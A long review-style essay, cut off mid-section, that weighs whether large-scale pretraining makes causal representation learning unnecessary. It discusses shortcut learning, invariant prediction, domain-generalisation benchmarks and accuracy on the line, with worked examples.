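# Whether large-scale pretraining makes explicit causal representation learning unnecessary

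## What causal representation learning promises and what pretraining offers

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover, from raw data such as pixels, the variables that generated the data and the causal relations among them. Its proponents expect models built on those variables to keep working when conditions change. Pretraining is another approach to the same goal. Engineers train one large model on broad data with a general objective, such as predicting missing words, then adapt it to particular tasks, without building in any causal structure. Many researchers think that large enough models trained on varied enough data will keep working when conditions change anyway, and that causal methods are impractical. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), who defend causal methods in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the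 Solution*, list this view as a dominant alternative to their own.

### A cow on grass and a cow on a beach

The usual illustration of the problem comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image-labelling service on photographs of cows. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For a third photograph, also by the sea, it returned "mammal" but not "cow".

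Because three photographs are only anecdotal evidence, they also measured the effect using wildlife cameras that animals trigger by walking past. Their classifier mislabelled 19% of new pictures from the ten places in its training data, and 41% of pictures from nine other places in the same region with the same species. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at the new places. The classifier had started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so pretraining on the scale of 2018 did not solve the problem, and the dispute is about whether far larger pretraining does.

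A structural causal model makes the trouble precise. It is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and noise. For animal photographs a crude one might be

$$L := U_L, \quad A := f_A(L, U_A), \quad B := f_B(L, U_B), \quad X := g(A, B, U_X).$$

The location $L$ influences the animal $A$ and the background $B$, which together produce the image $X$. The $U$ terms are noise. Location is a confounder, a common cause that makes $A$ and $B$ correlate even though neither affects the other.

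An intervention sets a variable from outside instead of observing its value. Cutting the animal out of a photograph and pasting it onto sand is the intervention do(B = sand), which replaces the equation for $B$ with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. Observing sand makes a cow unlikely, because the photograph was probably taken in a desert. Changing the background doesn't change which animal is shown, so P(A = cow | do(B = sand)) equals P(A = cow). A model that has only learned how often cows and sand occur together will underestimate this probability.

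Ordinary training does little to make a model get it right. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) sets up the cow problem with camels as the second class. If a training set has equal numbers of each, with nine in ten cows on grass and nine in ten camels on sand, a rule that uses only the ground is right 90% of the time. Empirical risk minimisation, the technical name for ordinary training, minimises the average error on the training data, so it selects this rule over any rule about body shape that is right 88% of the time. (A real network would mix the two cues.) The ground is a shortcut, also called a spurious correlation, which is a cue that predicts the target in training but stops doing so when conditions change. Such a change is a distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use.

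The ground rule scores 100% on cows on grass and 0% on cows on sand, but average accuracy hides this difference. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst.

Shortcuts of this kind also occur outside animal photography. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. Each hospital's scans form a domain, the field's term for data collected under one set of conditions.

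Domains also offer a way out. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between cow and grass varies, and that variation marks it as unreliable. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the routine practice of shuffling all the data together destroys exactly this information. They give a small numerical example, in which a variable $X_1$ causes the target $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

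$$Y := X_1 + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2, \qquad X_2 := Y + \text{noise of variance } 1.$$

$X_1$ is a causal feature, an input that causes the target $Y$. $X_2$ is an anticausal feature, an input that $Y$ causes. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from both puts weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$. In a domain with $\sigma^2 = 10$, $X_2$ gets a weight of 0.91 and $X_1$ gets 0.09. In a domain with $\sigma^2 = 20$, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05. If an intervention then sets $X_2$ to a million, the prediction is off by more than 900,000. A predictor that uses only $X_1$ gives it a weight of 1 in every domain, and the intervention on $X_2$ does not affect its predictions.

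A method can't simply select the causal inputs from a photograph. In a picture of a cow, every pixel is an effect of the animal, and no single pixel represents it. The method first has to infer the useful variables from the pixels.

### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) set out this search as a research programme in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*. Most earlier work on causality started from variables that someone had already chosen and measured, such as blood pressure or income. Schölkopf and colleagues ask for a method that uses observations $X = G(S_1, \dots, S_n)$, where $G$ is an unknown nonlinear function, to learn both the variables $S_1, \dots, S_n$ and the equations that link them.

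The programme rests on an assumption about the world, the principle of independent causal mechanisms. It holds that the process generating a system's variables consists of autonomous modules, which neither influence nor carry information about each other. In probabilities, the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable given its direct causes ("parents", PA):

$$P(S_1, \dots, S_n) = \prod_{i} P(S_i \mid \mathrm{PA}_i).$$

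A joint distribution can be split in many mathematically valid ways, but the causal split has a practical advantage because parts of it can carry over from one setting to another. Weather stations in Austria and Switzerland illustrate this. The two countries have different spreads of altitude, so their joint distributions of altitude and temperature differ. Altitude affects temperature through the same physics in both countries, so P(temperature | altitude) carries over almost unchanged, whereas P(altitude | temperature) changes with the spread of altitudes.

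This leads them to the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which is that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few of the causal factors. Moving the cow from meadow to beach changes nearly every pixel, but only the part of the structural causal model that produces backgrounds. A model whose parts matched the structural equations could keep the parts for cows unchanged and adapt the rest from a few examples. They sketch an architecture in which an encoder turns the image into a short list of noise variables, structural equations turn those into causal variables, and a decoder turns the causal variables back into an image.

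Much of this attractive picture is conditional. The hypothesis describes a tendency, covers small changes, and applies only once a method has the right variables, which a good fit to the data does not guarantee. Moran and Aragam (2026) show this in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* for the simplest case, where a few independent, normally distributed factors combine linearly to produce the data. Rotating the factors and adjusting the weights to match gives a new model that fits exactly as well as the old one. If the factors were "animal" and "background", their sum and difference (suitably rescaled) would account for the same pictures, and no amount of data could distinguish one pair from the other.

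Identifiability, which fails here, means that the data and assumptions together determine the underlying variables, up to specified harmless changes such as reordering. A proof shows that the variables in nonlinear models also can't be recovered from unlabelled data without further assumptions. Much of the field's effort has gone into finding assumptions, or kinds of data, that restore identifiability. *The third pillar of causal analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes most of the results so far as theoretical, though it lists uses in climate physics, ecology and biomedicine. It also reports that the standard scores for judging a learned representation can be high when the representation has recovered the wrong variable, because causally related variables predict each other. The lack of a dependable way to check results is a serious gap for a programme whose selling point is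 reliability.

### The case for scale

Two years before the causal programme appeared in that form, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton argued against building human knowledge into AI systems. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) draws on seventy years of AI research to conclude that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, massive search beat programs that encoded human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat models of phonemes and the vocal tract. Early computer vision methods searched for edges and generalised cylinders, but modern networks, which keep only convolution and a few invariances, perform much better. Sutton argues that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, but progress then stalls. He would build in only methods that let a system make its own discoveries.

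Sutton's essay does not mention causality, and how far it counts against the causal programme is debatable. The researchers whose methods lost out in its examples had coded specific content by hand. Schölkopf and colleagues want a network to learn its variables from data, with only assumptions about how mechanisms behave built in. This is closer to what Sutton recommends, although he names objects and symmetries among the things to leave out. The games he cites are also a favourable case for his argument. A chess program can try any move and compute what follows, so more computation lets it perform more interventions, whereas adding photographs of cows on grass to a training set provides none.

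In practice, scale has come to mean foundation models, which are pretrained models that serve as the base for many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term. Training usually starts with self-supervision, where the correct answers come from the data itself. The language model BERT learned to fill in a blanked-out word, as in "I like ___ sprouts". CLIP, a family of models important in this dispute, learned to match images with their captions, and can then classify images without further training. Because nobody has to label the data by hand, training sets can be enormous.

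After pretraining, developers adapt the model to a task. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task, or simply describe the task in a prompt. Current language models go through several rounds of adaptation, and *When Does Pre-Trained Capacity Help Causal Learning?* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and objectives in the style of reinforcement learning. Bommasani and colleagues stress that such models develop abilities that no one designed. For example, GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters to its predecessor's 1.5 billion, could learn a task from a prompt alone. They stress equally that every adapted model inherits the flaws of its base, so if the base model associates cows with grass, the models built on it may do the same.

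Schölkopf and colleagues include pretraining in their own framework. They seek a predictor whose worst-case error is small across all the distributions that a given set of interventions could produce. Pretraining on a huge and varied corpus approximates this by enriching the training distribution. But it is still empirical risk minimisation, so it helps only if the corpus is diverse enough to contain information about the conditions the model will later encounter.

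They also ask why one cannot just train a huge model on all possible interventions. They answer that nobody can test in advance whether the data are diverse enough, and that if the data are not, the error under an unseen shift can be arbitrarily large. They add that a learner that ignores valid assumptions should do worse than one that uses them. Both points are reasonable, but neither is decisive. The first concerns a worst case that may not occur for a long time, and the second matters most when data are scarce. They also grant that in the short term, bigger models trained on bigger datasets can often beat the benchmarks for distribution shift.

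"Toward Causal Representation Learning" (2021) also notes that reinforcement learning sometimes estimates the effects of interventions directly, because the system acts and then observes the results. This point matters more now than it did in 2021. Developers routinely train language models with reinforcement learning, so the models no longer learn from passive observation alone.

### Three claims about what scale makes unnecessary

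"Scale makes causal representation learning unnecessary" can mean at least three things:

- Scale gives robustness to distribution shifts.
- Scale produces the causal variables inside the network.
- Scale lets a model answer questions about interventions.

Robustness is the easiest of these to test, for example by counting a model's errors on images of cows on beaches. In *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026) describe the rationale behind foundation models as the expectation that exposure to very diverse data will give a model whatever it needs to generalise to unseen distributions. The best-known support for this is CLIP's steady performance across unusual image sets. Geirhos and colleagues took the opposite view, that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude. Part of this disagreement may come from conflating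 the quantity of data with their variety. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) separates the two in models trained from scratch, and finds that diversity of combinations drives generalisation to new combinations, while more data alone is insufficient. Images of cows on sand, snow and tarmac might therefore improve robustness where a million more of cows on grass would do little.

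Accuracy cannot show whether a network represents the causal variables. Researchers have to find something in its activations that represents the animal separately from the ground, and then show that the network uses it. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) reports a "growing but heavily-debated belief" that foundation models have learned the true generative factors of their data. The paper itself makes the more modest suggestion that they learn a relaxed version of the causal variables, which it calls concepts. It defines a concept as a linear direction, or set of directions, in a model's internal space, and proves that data from $n+2$ suitable environments can identify $n$ elementary concepts, far fewer environments than recovering every underlying variable would typically take. The theorem shows what the data can determine, but not whether models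 trained on the web learn it. In their language-model experiments, the researchers assume that the models do for the concept of truth, citing earlier evidence.

The natural way to test whether a model understands interventions is to ask it questions with known answers about what would happen if someone changed something. Willig, Zečević and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?*, found the field split between people who took the models' results as support for scaling and people who worried about the models' reasoning and interpretability. Scores on causal questions can still depend heavily on how the questions are presented. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-8B answers 35.4% of questions correctly in symbolic form and 19.8% in ordinary language.

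Success on one claim does not guarantee success on the others. A classifier trained on cows in every imaginable setting could be robust without a separate variable for the background. A network could represent animal and background separately and still use both in its final layer. A language model could correctly answer that a cow moved to a beach is still a cow because thousands of documents imply it. Robustness and causal knowledge may still be linked. Binkyte and colleagues cite a theorem by Richens and Everitt that agents robust across environments must have learned a causal model, but it applies to agents under stated conditions and does not cover image classifiers in general.

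Many researchers on the causal side now want to make a small addition to pretraining rather than replace it. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim concede that existing methods for learning invariant features do not consistently beat empirical risk minimisation on standard benchmarks. Their method keeps a pretrained representation frozen and trains only a classifier on top, against an adversary that varies a hidden confounder while the mechanism producing the label stays fixed. On a set of coloured digits where the link between colour and label reverses at test time, it reaches 76% accuracy, while established methods fall to around 10%. However, that test isolates the failure the method targets. On more realistic image sets, they describe their results only as competitive.

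Binkyte and colleagues defend a hybrid on more general grounds. They distinguish explicit causal methods, which use a causal graph, from implicit ones, which encourage causal behaviour through varied data and training objectives. They expect large models to rely mostly on implicit methods, with explicit constraints where someone must be able to inspect the result. Implicit methods can settle on a stable but spurious correlation if every training environment shares the same confounder. In their simulation of hospital readmissions, a model with access to the causal graph did best on fairness, privacy and explainability, but the implicit method, trained across many environments with only partial causal knowledge, did better at a hospital outside the training data.

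## Whether predictors built on causes generalise better

Proponents of causal representation learning assume that a predictor built on the causes of its target will generalise better to new conditions than one that uses every available correlation. Researchers can test this without extracting variables from pixels, because medical records and census tables already have named variables. They can pick out the causes by hand and compare the two kinds of predictor. In theory, the causal predictor does better under assumptions that are easy to state. On most of the real datasets tried, ordinary training on all the variables has done at least as well, and much of the debate since has been about whether those datasets were a fair test.

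### The worst-case guarantee

Suppose an opponent looks at a predictor and then picks the test domain that hurts it most. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, worked out which predictor does best in this game. They call a set of features invariant if the distribution of the target given those features is the same in every domain. If the opponent may choose any distribution that respects the invariance, no predictor has a smaller worst-case squared error than a regression on the invariant set alone. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the causal version in one line:

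$$\arg\min_b \max_{e \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}\left[(Y^e - X^e b)^2\right] = \text{causal parameter}.$$

Here $b$ is a vector of feature weights, and $\mathcal{F}$ contains every domain $e$ that keeps the equation for $Y$ the same, however much it changes the features. The direct causes of $Y$ are an invariant set across these domains, because $Y$ depends on them through the same equation with the same noise.

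A predictor might rely on another feature besides the causes, such as the ground under a cow. For any domain it might be tested on, there is another with the same causes and the same target in which the ground is pure noise. Relying on the ground in that second domain can only add error, so the predictor's worst-case error is at least as high as that of a predictor that uses only the causes.

The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

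- The features include every direct cause of the target, and no hidden confounder links them to it.
- The equation that produces the target is the same in the test domain as in training.
- The test domain differs through interventions on the features, never on the target itself.
- Those interventions can be arbitrarily large.

Training data can show whether the link between causes and target was stable across the training domains, but not whether it will hold in a new one. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge this, and believe that nothing nontrivial can be said about unseen domains without assuming some such stability.

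A worst-case guarantee is also weak evidence about typical performance. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse an example with one anticausal feature whose link to the target varies at random between domains. If the link averages zero, the invariant predictor also has a lower average error than ordinary regression on the pooled data. If the average is not zero, the invariant predictor does better only when the link varies enough. Using every stable feature is not always best either. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) constructs a case in which a predictor using all of them has a larger worst-case error than one using fewer.

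### Finding the causes from several domains

Building a predictor on causes requires knowing what they are. Invariant causal prediction, which Bühlmann helped develop, tries to infer them from invariance across domains. It tests every subset of features for whether the target's distribution given that subset is the same in all training domains, then keeps only the features that appear in every subset that passes. With a 5% significance level, the output contains only true causes at least 95% of the time, but it may contain very few or none if the training domains are too alike.

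Photographs have no columns to select from. Invariant risk minimisation, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed alongside their cow-and-camel example, therefore learns a representation $\Phi$ of the input together with a classifier $w$ on top of it:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R^e(w' \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training domain } e,$$

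where $R^e$ is the average error in domain $e$. The constraint requires one classifier to be optimal in all domains at once. Where the link between cow and grass varies from country to country, a representation that reveals the ground would call for a different classifier in each, so the constraint excludes it. Solving this exactly is too hard for a neural network, and in practice the method adds a penalty that grows when a small change to the classifier would lower the error in some domain.

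The standard demonstration is Coloured MNIST, which *OoD Bench Quantifying and Understanding Two Dimensions of Out of Distribution Generalization* (2022) describes as a set of red and green digits in which the link between colour and label flips between environments. In experiments from *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), baseline methods did well in domains where the colour link was +90% and +80%, and poorly where it was −90%. Adding a training domain at +70% left performance in the worst case far below the typical case, whereas adding one at −80% closed most of the gap. This suggests that varied data can work, but only if it includes cases where the shortcut, here colour, predicts the opposite label.

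### How large a shift the causes need

Coloured MNIST reverses the shortcut almost completely. A small calculation shows how much of that reversal the causal predictor needs. It uses the equation from a simulation by Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*:

$$y = x + s \cdot r + \text{noise}.$$

Suppose a feature $x$ causes $y$, and a non-causal feature $r$ has an association of strength $s$ with $y$. Let $x$, $r$ and the noise be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. With training at $s = 1$, regression on both features predicts $y$ as $x + r$, and regression on $x$ alone predicts $y$ as $x$.

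In a new domain with a different $s$, the all-features predictor is off by $(s-1)r$ plus noise, so its mean squared error is $1 + (1-s)^2$. The causes-only predictor is off by $s \cdot r$ plus noise, so its mean squared error is $1 + s^2$.

| Link strength $s$ in the new domain | Error using all features | Error using causes only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (link gone) | 2 | 1 |
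| −1 (link reversed) | 5 | 2 |

The causes win only when $s$ falls below 0.5. A shortcut can lose almost half its strength and still be worth using.

If the formula is read as a structural equation, it makes $r$ a cause of $y$. A hidden confounder avoids this and gives the same threshold. Let $y = x + u + \text{noise}$, where $u is unmeasured and $r$ is an exact copy of it in training. If the correlation between $r$ and $u$ is $\rho$ in the new domain, the all-features error is $3 - 2\rho$ while the causes-only error stays at 2, and the two cross at $\rho = 0.5$. The causes-only predictor now has the same error in every domain, which is the kind of stability the minimax theorem describes, but its error is higher than that of the all-features predictor wherever $\rho$ exceeds 0.5.

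Whether causal predictors generalise better in practice therefore depends on how often real shifts are that severe.

### What happened on real datasets

Early evidence was discouraging for predictors built on causes. By 2020 researchers had published many methods for generalising to new domains, but had tested them on different datasets and networks, with different rules for choosing among trained models. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested nine algorithms on seven datasets using the same procedure, in a test suite called DomainBed. Carefully implemented empirical risk minimisation matched the state of the art on all seven. Scores on such benchmarks have since risen dramatically, but in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) link the rise to methods that start from networks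 pretrained on web-scale data, and consider it unclear whether the specialised training methods are improving.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, chose the causal features themselves instead of relying on an algorithm to find them. Their study therefore avoids an objection that a defender of causal prediction could raise about invariant risk minimisation, that it failed on images because it never found the causes. They used 16 classification tasks on tabular data, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with a natural split into domains. For each task, they used existing research to sort the features into groups. They counted a feature as causal if it almost certainly affects the target and reverse causation is hard to argue. A wider "arguably causal" group also included features with a plausible effect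 on the target, or with effects running both ways.

The domains in the diabetes task are racial groups. Education, sex, marital status and former smoking counted as causal. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis changes how people eat and insulin treatment can cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease were anticausal, since diabetes raises the risk of both.

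Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the best accuracy in both the original and the new domain, within error bars. Models using the arguably causal features came next, and those using only the strictly causal features came last. In seven tasks, the all-features models also lost significantly less accuracy in the new domain than the causal models did. The causal models lost less only in predicting hospital mortality, because they gave everyone the majority label. Even anticausal features, which are in theory the riskiest to rely on, improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had them.

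Automated methods did no better. In the eight tasks with enough training domains to run them, invariant risk minimisation and related methods never beat a standard model trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of six tasks.

This result is partly due to how strictly Nastl and Hardt sorted the features. They accepted only five of the 7,491 features in the hospital mortality data as causal, and in seven of the 16 tasks, models trained on the causal features did little more than predict the more common label. Leaving out real causes also breaks the theorem's first assumption. But strict sorting can't be the whole explanation, because the arguably causal set for the same hospital data has 1,445 features and still did not beat the full set. Nastl and Hardt also drew 500 random subsets of features for each task, and the only ones that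 clearly beat the full set were a few in a task about whether a student will answer a question correctly. Those few all left out the skill that the question tests, which is one of the clearest causes in the study.

They do not think their findings contradict the theory, since in their own simulations, too, causal features did better only after a strong shift. Instead, they question the theory's assumptions, particularly that causal effects are the same everywhere. Smaller classes seem to have improved results much more in Tennessee than in California, and social scientists regard such variation as normal. They also suggest why using all the features works. If a new domain differs only in its proportions of different kinds of people, and the odds of the outcome for each kind stay the same, then the best predictor in the old domain is still the best in the new one.

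Machlanski and colleagues reply that the study did not test stable causes. They re-examined its plots of how much each feature's relation to the target shifted between domains, for three of the tasks where the causal predictors lost by the most. For several "causal" features the relation shifted a great deal, including place of birth and race in the income task, and age and difficulty with seeing in the public health insurance task. For many non-causal features it barely shifted. A predictor that drops stable features and keeps unstable ones will do worse. They conclude that either the causal labels were wrong or there were hidden confounders.

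This is a fair defence of the theorem, though the plots can't fully settle the matter. The relation between one cause and the target can shift when the other causes have a new distribution, even if the mechanism stays the same. The defence also weakens the practical case for predicting from causes. By this account, Nastl and Hardt failed to pick out the stable features even with named variables, published research and a medical practitioner to consult. The task is harder still for a method that must first infer its variables from pixels.

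### Accuracy on the line

Research on images supplied a second reason for doubting that shortcuts matter much. Train many different models on the same data, plot each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy in a new domain, and the points often fall close to a straight line. The name for this pattern is accuracy on the line. Formally, there is a slope $a$ and a small tolerance $\epsilon$ such that, for every model $f$,

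$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)) - a \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f))\right| \le \epsilon,$$

where ID stands for in-distribution (familiar) data, OOD for out-of-distribution data, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. (This $\Phi$ has nothing to do with the representation in invariant risk minimisation.) Models that sit above the line have "effective robustness", a measure that figures heavily in arguments about CLIP.

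A positive slope supports the case for scale, because it means that whatever makes a model better on familiar data also makes it better on unfamiliar data, with no need to know which features are causes. If shortcuts were common and harmful, the models that exploited them best should score higher on familiar data and lower on unfamiliar data, and the line should slope down.

Models that are more accurate on data resembling their training data are sometimes less accurate on data from a different distribution. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, found this inverse pattern on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, and on four of five other datasets. An earlier large study had reported no such pattern.

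Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this pattern counts against the benchmarks. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. A benchmark that shows accuracy on the line therefore contains no harmful shift in the shortcut, so success on it can't demonstrate robustness to such a shift. Most of the leading datasets they audited showed accuracy on the line.

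An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one such condition, which matches the calculation above. The non-causal correlation must reverse in the new domain or become weak enough relative to the noise. In the $x$-and-$r$ example, that means an $s$ below 0.5. At any higher $s$, the predictor that uses the shortcut is better in both the training domain and the new one, so it scores higher on the benchmark.

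Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates what such a benchmark can miss. A model trained to detect collapsed lungs learned to look for a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. If the test images from every hospital show treated patients, the tube remains an excellent predictor and the model still scores well, even though the patients who need the model don't yet have a tube.

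The objection risks being circular. If researchers accept only benchmarks on which shortcuts fail, methods that avoid shortcuts will look good because of how the benchmarks were chosen, and nobody will have learned how often shortcuts fail in ordinary use. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which partly addresses the problem because nobody designs these events to make classifiers fail.

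A second study, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), examines whether good average accuracy in the new domains of existing benchmarks can hide large groups of examples on which models that are more accurate on familiar data do worse. For their method, OODSelect, the researchers trained between several hundred and 4,200 models on each dataset's familiar domains and recorded which test examples each model got right. They then searched for a subset of a given size on which accuracy correlated as negatively as possible with accuracy on familiar data. To guard against flukes, they measured the final correlation on models not used in the search.

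On the wildlife-camera photographs from Beery and colleagues, the correlation across the whole test location was 0.89. On a subset of up to 1,000 photographs, about 16% of the total, it was −0.77. The photographs left out resembled the training data, such as a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight, while the selected ones included half-hidden animals and infrared shots. For chest X-rays the correlation was 0.86 overall and −0.60 on a subset containing 55,000 of the 71,433 scans. The subsets varied a lot in size:

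| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset with correlation around −0.3 or lower | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects from four photo collections (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
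| Objects in photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

An optimiser searched for these subsets, so their negative correlations could be an artefact of the selection. However, random subsets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the method isn't simply collecting hard cases. The X-ray result also held when the models used for the search and those used for the check came from different families of architecture. Wrong labels are harder to rule out, because a better model will contradict a wrong label more often, and that alone produces a negative correlation. This could plausibly explain the result for 250 sketches, but hardly for three-quarters of a hospital's X-rays. The check used new models on the same examples, so it shows that many models share a weakness on these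 cases but doesn't give a hospital a way to recognise such patients in advance.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested vision-language models, such as CLIP, without training them on the benchmarks' familiar domains. On the selected subsets the correlation stayed positive, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on the tissue slides. They warn against reading this as robustness. A vision-language model may have seen neither part of a benchmark before, or both if its pretraining data included the public datasets. The subsets capture the shortcuts in one particular training set, and a model trained on other data may well avoid those but have its own, as later worst-group tests of CLIP models suggest.

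### With a few labelled examples from the new domain

A hospital that adopts a model can usually label a few of its own cases, although most of this debate assumes that nothing is known about the new domain in advance. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) ask how much causal knowledge adds when such labels are available. They study linear regression with plenty of data from the old domain and $n$ labelled samples from the new one. Causal knowledge, which may be incomplete, supplies a list of feature sets that might be invariant. Each set yields a candidate predictor trained on the old data, and the new samples help to choose among them.

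Their main result is a threshold. The new samples can identify the best candidate if its error is lower than every other candidate's by more than about

$$\frac{\log(\text{number of candidates})}{n},$$

provided the old data are ample, the best candidate is itself good, and $n$ is at least roughly proportional to the number of features. With 512 candidates and 100 labelled samples, the ratio is about 0.06 in units of squared error, ignoring constants. They also prove a matching limit for two candidates: if the gap is smaller than about $1/n$, no algorithm can reliably exploit the better one, even with unlimited data from the old domain.

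A toy model of skin cancer has two causes and two symptoms. Moving to a new population shifts both causes and one symptom by an amount $t$, but the other symptom keeps its relation to the disease. A predictor that uses only the causes has an error of 1, whatever $t$ is. Adding the stable symptom cuts this to 1/2. Using all four features gives $1/3 + t^2/9$, which is the lowest of the three until $t$ passes about 1.2. So the best robust predictor uses a symptom as well as the causes, and when the shift is small, the best predictor uses all the features regardless of their causal role.

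Methods that search for causes also fail in this example. If the old data come from two domains that differ only in one of the causes, invariant causal prediction returns only that cause. The other cause then shifts in the new population, and the error grows without limit as $t$ increases. Invariant risk minimisation learns the same predictor as ordinary training, whose error also grows without limit.

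A few labelled cases correct much of this. The gap between stable and unstable candidates grows with $t^2$, so larger shifts require fewer samples to reject the unstable ones. In simulations with eight candidates, four labelled samples were too few to reject the bad ones at medium shifts, while eight reduced the error markedly. When $t$ is close to 1.2, the samples don't show whether the all-features predictor or the one with the stable symptom is better, but choosing the wrong one adds very little error.

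Real data may provide much less causal knowledge to start from. When Kostin and colleagues tried to predict the activity of one gene from that of nine others, no set of features passed the invariance tests, probably because so many unmeasured variables affect the network. They then used all 512 possible subsets of the nine genes, which amounts to having no causal knowledge.

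## How varied training data produces robustness

Pretraining requires no list of causes and no invariance test, so any robustness it produces has to come from the data. Varied data could produce robustness in two ways. First, a web-sized dataset shows the same object in so many settings that shortcuts become less predictive, so ordinary training relies on them less. Second, the dataset includes many of the conditions that older benchmarks treated as new, such as sketches and blurred photographs, so testing the model on them may involve no real shift.

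### How variety weakens a shortcut

The equation from the previous section, $y = x + s \cdot r + \text{noise}$, shows the first effect. Suppose the training data come from several domains in which the shortcut $r$ has different strengths $s$. Regression on the pooled data gives $r$ a coefficient equal to the average strength $\bar{s}$, weighted by domain size. In a new domain with strength $s$, the mean squared error is $1 + (s - \bar{s})^2$.

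| Training data | Weight on the shortcut | Error where $s = 1$ | Error where $s = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with $s = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 90% with $s = 1$, 10% with $s = -1$ | 0.8 | 1.04 | 4.24 |
| Half with $s = 1$, half with $s = -1$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |

When the data are balanced, ordinary training produces a predictor that uses only the causes, even though no one specifies which variable is the cause. A few counterexamples barely shift the result toward that predictor. Ten times as much data in the same 90:10 proportions would leave the weight at 0.8, so only changing the proportions helps.

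A large network is also more flexible than a regression. If it can recognise an image's domain, it can keep using the shortcut in domains where the shortcut works, so variety weakens the shortcut less than the table suggests.

### Effective robustness

Because of accuracy on the line, a high score under a shift may only mean that a model is better in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced a measure that subtracts this effect, effective robustness. Researchers first fit a curve $\beta$ to a set of baseline models, usually trained on ImageNet, to predict accuracy on the shifted images from accuracy on ImageNet. The effective robustness $\rho$ of a new model $f$ is its distance above the curve:

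$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)), \qquad \text{logit}\,\beta(x) = w \cdot \text{logit}(x) + b,$$

where $\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, and $w$ and $b$ are fitted numbers.

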